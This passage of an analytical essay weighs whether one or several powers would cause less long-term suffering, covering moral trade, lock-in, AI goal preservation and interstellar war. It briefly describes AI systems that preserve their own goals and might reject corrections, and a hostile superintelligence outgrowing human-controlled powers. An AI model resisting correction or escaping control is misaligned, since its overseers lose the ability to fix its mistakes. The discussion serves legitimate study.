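Even rare threats could cancel the benefits of trade. Suppose trade ends the suffering of workers that use 10 percent of the world's resources. If the worst suffering is a hundred times as bad per unit of resources, a carried-out threat that uses 0.1 percent of the world's resources causes as much suffering as the trade prevented. For people who give priority to reducing suffering, trade therefore helps only if the parties can prevent almost all such threats or direct them at something harmless.

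Existing laws against blackmail usually apply to threats of clear and serious harm, and Forethought thinks it may be hard to draw an objective line that covers every threat against what somebody values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) adds that coordination may make a group easier to threaten with something all its members dislike. Forethought doesn't expect this risk to outweigh the benefits of coordination for the group, but people who mainly want to avoid bad outcomes would bear the risk without gaining as much from good ones.

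### Many people under one law

None of this requires several armed powers. Forethought's best case is ten thousand to a million powerholders, who could all be citizens of one state. Ten thousand armed powers, by contrast, would form about 50 million pairs that could fight. Forethought favours spreading power widely but warns against highly fragmented government, in which nobody can make millions of independent political units contribute to a shared good.

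The difficulty is free-riding. In the example with a million galaxy owners, each owner would most like to keep making copies of themselves while the others create happy strangers. They could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, so that nobody can stay out and still benefit. But if each person independently has a 99.999 percent chance of signing, the chance that all of them do is less than 1 in 20,000. If 90 percent of signatures are enough, each person may decide that their own signature probably won't affect the outcome. Forethought even worries that people would change their own values to avoid contributing.

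Governments solve this problem with taxes, and they can also enforce moral trades. Ord suggests that each party could deposit money that it would lose if it broke the deal. Suppose a company could save 2 units by secretly using suffering workers, and an inspector would catch it 10 percent of the time. To deter this, the deposit must be larger than 20 units. If both parties are subject to the same law, a court can hold the deposits and decide whether the company has cheated. If the parties are armed powers, somebody would have to persuade each of them to hand over a large sum and accept the verdict.

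A common law makes trade safer, but it also gives the majority more control over minorities. Forethought notes that a majority could ban things it doesn't care about but a minority values highly. A minority that cares about suffering might still get its way by exchanging votes, but only if the majority needs them. For example, a small party may support a government's budget in return for the one policy it cares about most. Ord considers such exchanges the best-known real examples of moral trade.

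People disagree about whether separate powers are worth keeping for the sake of variety. One suggestion in the March 2026 discussion of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* was that two alternative systems would allow comparison, healthy competition and moral trade. One commenter was more worried about war, threats and wasteful competition in space, and preferred that the United States and China build a joint superintelligence. The commenter seems right that people with different values don't need separate armies to trade. But a joint system would preserve that trade only if people with different values kept a real share of power within it.

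Shared government can also fund harmful things. A million people who would together pay for happy strangers would, for the same reason, pay to punish wrongdoers if each valued that a little. Forethought says people might coordinate to fund excessive punishment, though it expects that most people's values won't be directly opposed. If people could not coordinate, each would spend the money on private projects instead, and the people they wanted to punish would be better off.

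## Whether the number of powers lasts: lock-in and space

Rome ruled the whole Mediterranean for about four centuries, but by the year 500 several kingdoms had divided its western half. A future single power could break up too, and several rivals could become one without anyone pushing for it. If either happened, changing the number of powers earlier would make little difference to the far future, where almost all of the suffering at stake would occur.

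### How a change can wash out

Let *a* be the chance in any year that several powers become one, either because they merge or because one outgrows the rest. Let *b* be the chance that a single power splits. Now compare a world that starts with one power and a world that starts with several. After *t* years, the world that started with one is still more likely to have a single power, by a margin of

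$$(1-a-b)^t$$

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5 percent, the margin is 37 percentage points after a century and less than 1 after five centuries. In total, the early start adds only about 100 years under a single power. Either process alone would be enough to make the margin shrink. If rivals were bound to merge soon anyway, the early start would hardly matter, even if a single power never split once formed.

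Lock-in would stop both processes. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that the current number of powers becomes permanent, efforts that raise the probability of a single power today by δ would raise the probability of a permanent one by only about half of δ. The 1 unit of suffering prevented in the earlier example would shrink to about half a unit, while any suffering caused by the struggle to create a single power would still count in full.

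DiGiovanni uses lock-in to answer a general objection to work on the far future, that nobody can predict what today's actions will lead to. If the world may soon enter one of two lasting states, and one is more prone to astronomical suffering, people only need to predict how their actions affect which state it enters. They still have to work out which state is worse, and the two sides disagree about whether that is a unipolar or a multipolar future.

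### How AI could make goals last

Human rulers die, and successors reinterpret or abandon a ruler's goals. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals and build institutions that competently pursue them for millions or even trillions of years.

Part of the reason is that people can copy digital information and check it for errors. If an institution stores its goals in three places, and each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of damage before the next check, the chance that most copies are damaged is 0.03 percent. With nine copies, it is about one in 80 million. After each check, the institution can repair the damaged copies from the good ones, so errors don't build up. This procedure only corrects random damage, so it can't remove a flaw that all the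 copies share or settle what an old goal requires in a situation its makers never imagined.

An AI system may also protect its goals without anyone asking it to. DiGiovanni explains that such a system evaluates its plans by its current goals, so it will usually favor plans that give its successors the same goals. William MacAskill warned in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the values in control when this becomes possible could last whether or not they are good.

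Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) lists things that could become permanent after AGI is developed, including a world government, the legal rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space. In one of its examples, a world government would reduce the risk of extinction from biological weapons this century from 1 percent to zero, but its authoritarian control would permanently make civilisation 5 percent less valuable. If extinction has a value of zero and a free future has a value of 1, the expected value of the future is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Someone who counts only suffering would need different figures, but for them too, a permanent order could prevent one disaster and still do more harm in the long run.

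Lock-in on this scale remains speculative. Holden Karnofsky argues that this may be the most important century in history, but in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls lock-in a weak point of that argument. He describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and says it relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. The 2022 report by Riedel and his co-authors is much more thorough, but no institution has yet come close to lasting a million years.

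### Governing across light years

Space settlement would severely test any lock-in, because no order or warning can travel faster than light. A signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. Getting a reply from the nearest star would take more than eight years, and a message would take roughly 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

Torres argued in *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018) that these distances would make settled space extremely violent, and summarised the argument in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018). Settlers on different planets would adapt to different environments, modify their bodies and brains in different ways, and develop their own languages, religions and forms of government. Eventually some might doubt that others were conscious, and so feel no duty to spare them pain.

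Such groups would find it hard to trust one another. If one built defences, its neighbours might suspect that it was preparing an attack and arm themselves in turn. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace. On Earth, a government can protect people from their neighbours, but in space its police could arrive decades too late to help. Gliese 581, a star that Torres mentions, is 20.4 light years away. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 82 years to get there, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to come back.

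Torres doesn't expect deterrence to keep the peace either. With billions of civilisations, a victim might not know who had attacked it, and a powerful enough weapon might leave nobody to retaliate. Each civilisation would therefore be tempted to strike before a neighbour became dangerous. In a passage quoted by Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Torres concludes that people should welcome every second of delay in settling space.

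Torres credits *Dark Skies* (2020), a then-unpublished book by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, with inspiring the argument. According to a summary on Bookbot, a bookselling site, Deudney argues that the Space Age has already made nuclear war more likely, which people overlook because they don't think of ballistic missiles as space weapons. He thinks colonising space could add new dangers instead of reducing existing ones. Torres gives the example of someone redirecting asteroids to use as bombs.

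The delays also worsen the ordinary causes of war. If a rival 20.4 light years away grows by 5 percent a year, it is already about 2.7 times as strong as it looks. A fleet sent against it at a quarter of the speed of light would find it about 145 times as strong as it appeared at launch. This should discourage attacks, at least on rivals that are still growing. But it also makes terms that match each side's strength hard to agree on, and gives a civilisation that expects to fall behind a reason to strike early.

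### Settlements that carry their rules with them

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Cirkovic (2018) objects that Torres's argument lumps together very different kinds of settlement. He considers delays of minutes or hours within the solar system trivial, and delays of years or decades comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. He thinks only delays of millennia or more could have some of the effects Torres fears. This seems right about Mars, but the comparison with ancient empires is less reassuring about the nearest stars, since many of those empires fought constantly and eventually fell apart.

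Cirkovic also expects that people who no longer evolve biologically will lose the aggression that evolution gave them. That would remove one motive for war, but not the bargaining problems that lead rational states to fight.

A better reply to Torres is that settlers' goals might not diverge much. If AI makes goals permanent, a single power could spread the same goals to every star. Settlers could cross the galaxy in 1,000 steps of 100 light years, with each settlement founding the next. If one founding in 1,000 permanently changed the goals, only 37 percent of the settlements at the far end would still have the original ones. If the rate were one in a million, 99.9 percent would.

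The founders could also send an AI system with each group of settlers to enforce a common set of laws. The system could act without Earth's permission to stop people from building certain weapons or tormenting digital minds. The settlements might then still count as one power, since Bostrom allows for a singleton held together by a moral code that enforces itself. But the founders could not easily correct a mistake in those laws. Even if they noticed it at once, a correction would take tens of thousands of years to reach the other side of the galaxy, and a system built to resist tampering might reject it.

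Cirkovic finds the idea of preventing diversity repugnant. He points out that people on Earth will also come to differ more from one another as technology advances, and that they are much easier to attack than people on distant planets. So if diversity inevitably led to war, we would have to suppress it here too. He blames attempts to impose uniformity, such as the wars of religion and the Stalinist purges, for history's greatest evils. This is a serious objection to a single power that makes everyone alike, but a weaker objection to one that only forbids war and torment.

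### Attack and defence between the stars

Whether separate civilisations would fight depends partly on whether attacking is easier than defending. Attackers may already have the advantage in Earth orbit. In *Offensive Dominance in Space*, Goodman argues that better military technology, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking of objects in space favour attackers and make conflict more likely.

Cirkovic expects defenders in a war between stars to have an overwhelming advantage unless one side has far better technology. Defenders know their own system, have short supply lines, can concentrate their forces, and can destroy whatever the attackers came for if they are about to lose. The attackers could instead take one of billions of undefended stars. *Space settlement and the time of perils* adds that distance may remove reasons to fight as well as opportunities, just as Bolivia and Bhutan,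 being far apart, have little to quarrel about.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge's *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) examines the most extreme case, a war between two galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. Each galaxy belongs to a civilisation that controls the energy of all its stars and has invented everything useful that physics allows. Millidge concludes that an attacker would have to use far more energy and material than the defender and could hardly ever wipe out a prepared defender. He is not a physicist and warns that he could be wrong about details.

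Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours explains the reasoning by comparing three weapons. Lasers arrive without warning, but the attacker has to aim at where the target will be in 2.5 million years, using information that is already 2.5 million years old. Lasers therefore work against planets and stars, which move predictably, but not against habitats that keep changing course. Missiles travelling close to the speed of light can steer towards a moving target, but defenders may see them coming and push them off course. Invasion fleets are the weakest option because they have to slow down, which makes them visible, and then fight far from home.

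Slowing down also takes a lot of fuel. As Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains, the ships can't count on any infrastructure at their destination, so they have to carry their braking fuel. A ship that travels at 20 percent of the speed of light and brakes with exhaust moving at 5 percent of that speed needs to set out with almost 60 times the mass it arrives with.

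Defenders get much less warning over shorter distances. If a missile travels at a fraction β of the speed of light from *D* light years away, a defender who sees the launch has this many years left before impact:

$$D\left(\frac{1}{\beta}-1\right)$$

| Origin of a missile at 90% of light speed | Distance in light years | Longest possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 4.2 | under 6 months |
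| Gliese 581 | 20.4 | 2.3 years |
| Far side of the galaxy | about 100,000 | about 11,000 years |
| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million | about 280,000 years |

Millidge's conclusion is therefore weaker evidence about the first settlements, which would be close together and probably small. He recognises that even a galactic civilisation could be vulnerable to a first strike while young, and that an ideological enemy might attack even though it would lose more than it gained.

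According to *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned physics review, several of Millidge's steps contain mistakes but his conclusion probably holds. One objection is that laser beams spread out. By the review's formula, the beam from an infrared laser with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre and an aperture 1,000 kilometres wide would spread to a radius of about 29 million kilometres by the time it reached the other galaxy. Focusing the beam on a target a few hundred kilometres across would require an aperture about 100 million kilometres wide.

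A beam that spread this much could still destroy a planet. Wiblin estimates that a galaxy's lasers might deliver 10^35 watts. If those beams covered an area with a radius of 29 million kilometres, about one part in 20 million of the power would hit an Earth-sized planet, enough to break it apart within a day. Defenders would therefore have to live in scattered, moving habitats.

The review also objects that deflecting a missile is harder than Millidge suggests. It estimates that deflecting a million-tonne missile would take about 10^20 joules. But accelerating that missile to 90 percent of the speed of light takes about a million times as much energy, so the defender keeps a large advantage if it sees the missile in time. A more damaging objection is that Millidge assumes two equally strong sides. The review considers inequality the normal case, and a civilisation with much better technology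 or many more resources might overcome the defender's advantage.

If defence does dominate, Torres is probably wrong to expect constant war. But the same advantage would protect a civilisation that torments its own digital minds, because no outsider could reach those minds to help. Threats and propaganda, unlike fleets, travel at the speed of light. An extortionist could threaten to create suffering at home unless a distant civilisation changed its behaviour. Even at a distance of 20 light years, though, the extortionist would wait more than 40 years for an answer. Cirkovic thinks ideologies will spread more easily through signals and self-copying software than through conquest, but he expects defences against them to improve too.

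### The race to settle first

A strong advantage for defenders would itself be a form of lock-in. Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, so a settlement phase of a few million years could decide who owns most of the universe's resources. Forethought suggests that groups might divide space roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. If so, several powers existing then could remain separate almost indefinitely.

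This would make the years just before settlement more dangerous. If two powers send ships from Earth at the same speed, the one that leaves first reaches every star first and could claim them all, so its rival has a strong reason to attack before the launch. But a small advantage in speed can matter more than an early start. Ships travelling at 50.5 percent of the speed of light overtake ships that left ten years earlier at 50 percent after about 500 light years, and reach every star beyond that distance first. Neither power can be sure that an early launch will win, which gives both a reason to agree on a division beforehand.

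A power that stays on Earth could also lose its position. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes a world with several superintelligent AI systems, where those under human control don't settle space, perhaps because the police forces, armies or companies that run them have no mandate to do so. A hostile system might have no such limits. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a system that could use even a small part of it might outgrow every power on Earth, leaving a single dominant power in space even if several had been carefully preserved on Earth.

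### If other civilisations exist

Torres's argument assumes that nobody else in the universe can settle it. Cirkovic calls the argument self-defeating if others can, because people who stayed on Earth would leave the galaxy to them, and they might be kinder than us or much crueller. If settlers did fight constantly, Earth would also be an easy target for one faction or another.

Wiblin agrees that a civilisation on a single planet is extremely vulnerable, because its position is predictable for billions of years. But nobody has destroyed life on Earth in the last billion years, so he thinks the chance that someone will do so in the next thousand is very low. Rushing into space to escape this threat, which probably doesn't exist, could therefore cause a conflict among humans.

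If a civilisation within reach exists, a single power on Earth is only one of several powers in a larger system. Unity would help that power because an outsider could not offer one country on Earth a share of the spoils for help against another. A single government could also make a binding promise on behalf of everyone, while a treaty with one of several rivals might not restrain the others.

Unity could also make Earth a more profitable target for extortion and a greater threat to outsiders, who might strike before the new power grows. These effects matter mainly between neighbouring stars. An answer to a proposal sent to a galaxy 2.5 million light years away would take five million years to arrive, so the two sides could hardly negotiate. Each would have to behave in ways the other could accept without discussion.

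If defence dominates, no neighbour could conquer a well-prepared galaxy, whether one power controlled it or a hundred, so unity would matter less for Earth's safety. Earth's values would matter more, because nobody outside could remove a cruel power that had settled the whole galaxy. A hundred powers with different values would probably leave some regions free of that cruelty.

### Four trajectories

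Four paths cover the main possibilities for how the number of powers could develop. The table gives each an invented amount of suffering, using the earlier figures of 10 units from conflict under permanent rivalry and 5 from everything else. If early unity fails, it lasts for a tenth of the future, and its break-up causes 3 extra units. If rivals reach an agreement, they do so after a tenth of the future and have only minor conflicts from then on.

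| Trajectory | Conflict on the way | Conflict afterwards | Other suffering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early unity that lasts | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Early unity that splits | 2 | 12 | 5 | 19 |
| Lasting rivalry | 0 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Rivalry that ends in agreement | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 6.5 |

With these figures, early unity is a gamble. Let *q* be the chance that it lasts and *r* the chance that rivals would otherwise reach an agreement. Early unity leads to less expected suffering only if

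$$q > 0.33 + 0.71\,r$$

Unity needs a 33 percent chance of lasting if rivals would never agree, and a 69 percent chance if they are as likely to agree as not. A value handshake would count as agreement here, even though it leaves only one power. Such a handshake differs from early unity mainly in how and when the rivals merge.

Other assumptions change the ranking. If a single power would cause 15 units of other suffering over the whole future instead of 5, even lasting unity is worse than lasting rivalry. If defence between the stars is so strong that permanent rivals cause only 2 units of suffering through conflict, lasting rivalry is as good as lasting unity, and early unity isn't worth any risk that it will split. But if early settlements are close enough to strike one another with little warning, rivalry could be far worse than the table assumes.

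Rivals may have to reach any agreement before their ships leave, because they can't recall them afterwards. Forethought therefore suggests a temporary ban on settling space or claiming its resources, and treaties that expire unless governments renew them. Caleb Peppiatt goes further in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), arguing that people should not start any effectively irreversible settlement, such as independent colonies that can expand further, until someone has demonstrated robust limits on the suffering it could cause. Kovic (2021) also wants rules in place before large-scale settlement begins, but doubts that governments will agree on them in time, because they have made almost no progress on governing space in recent decades.
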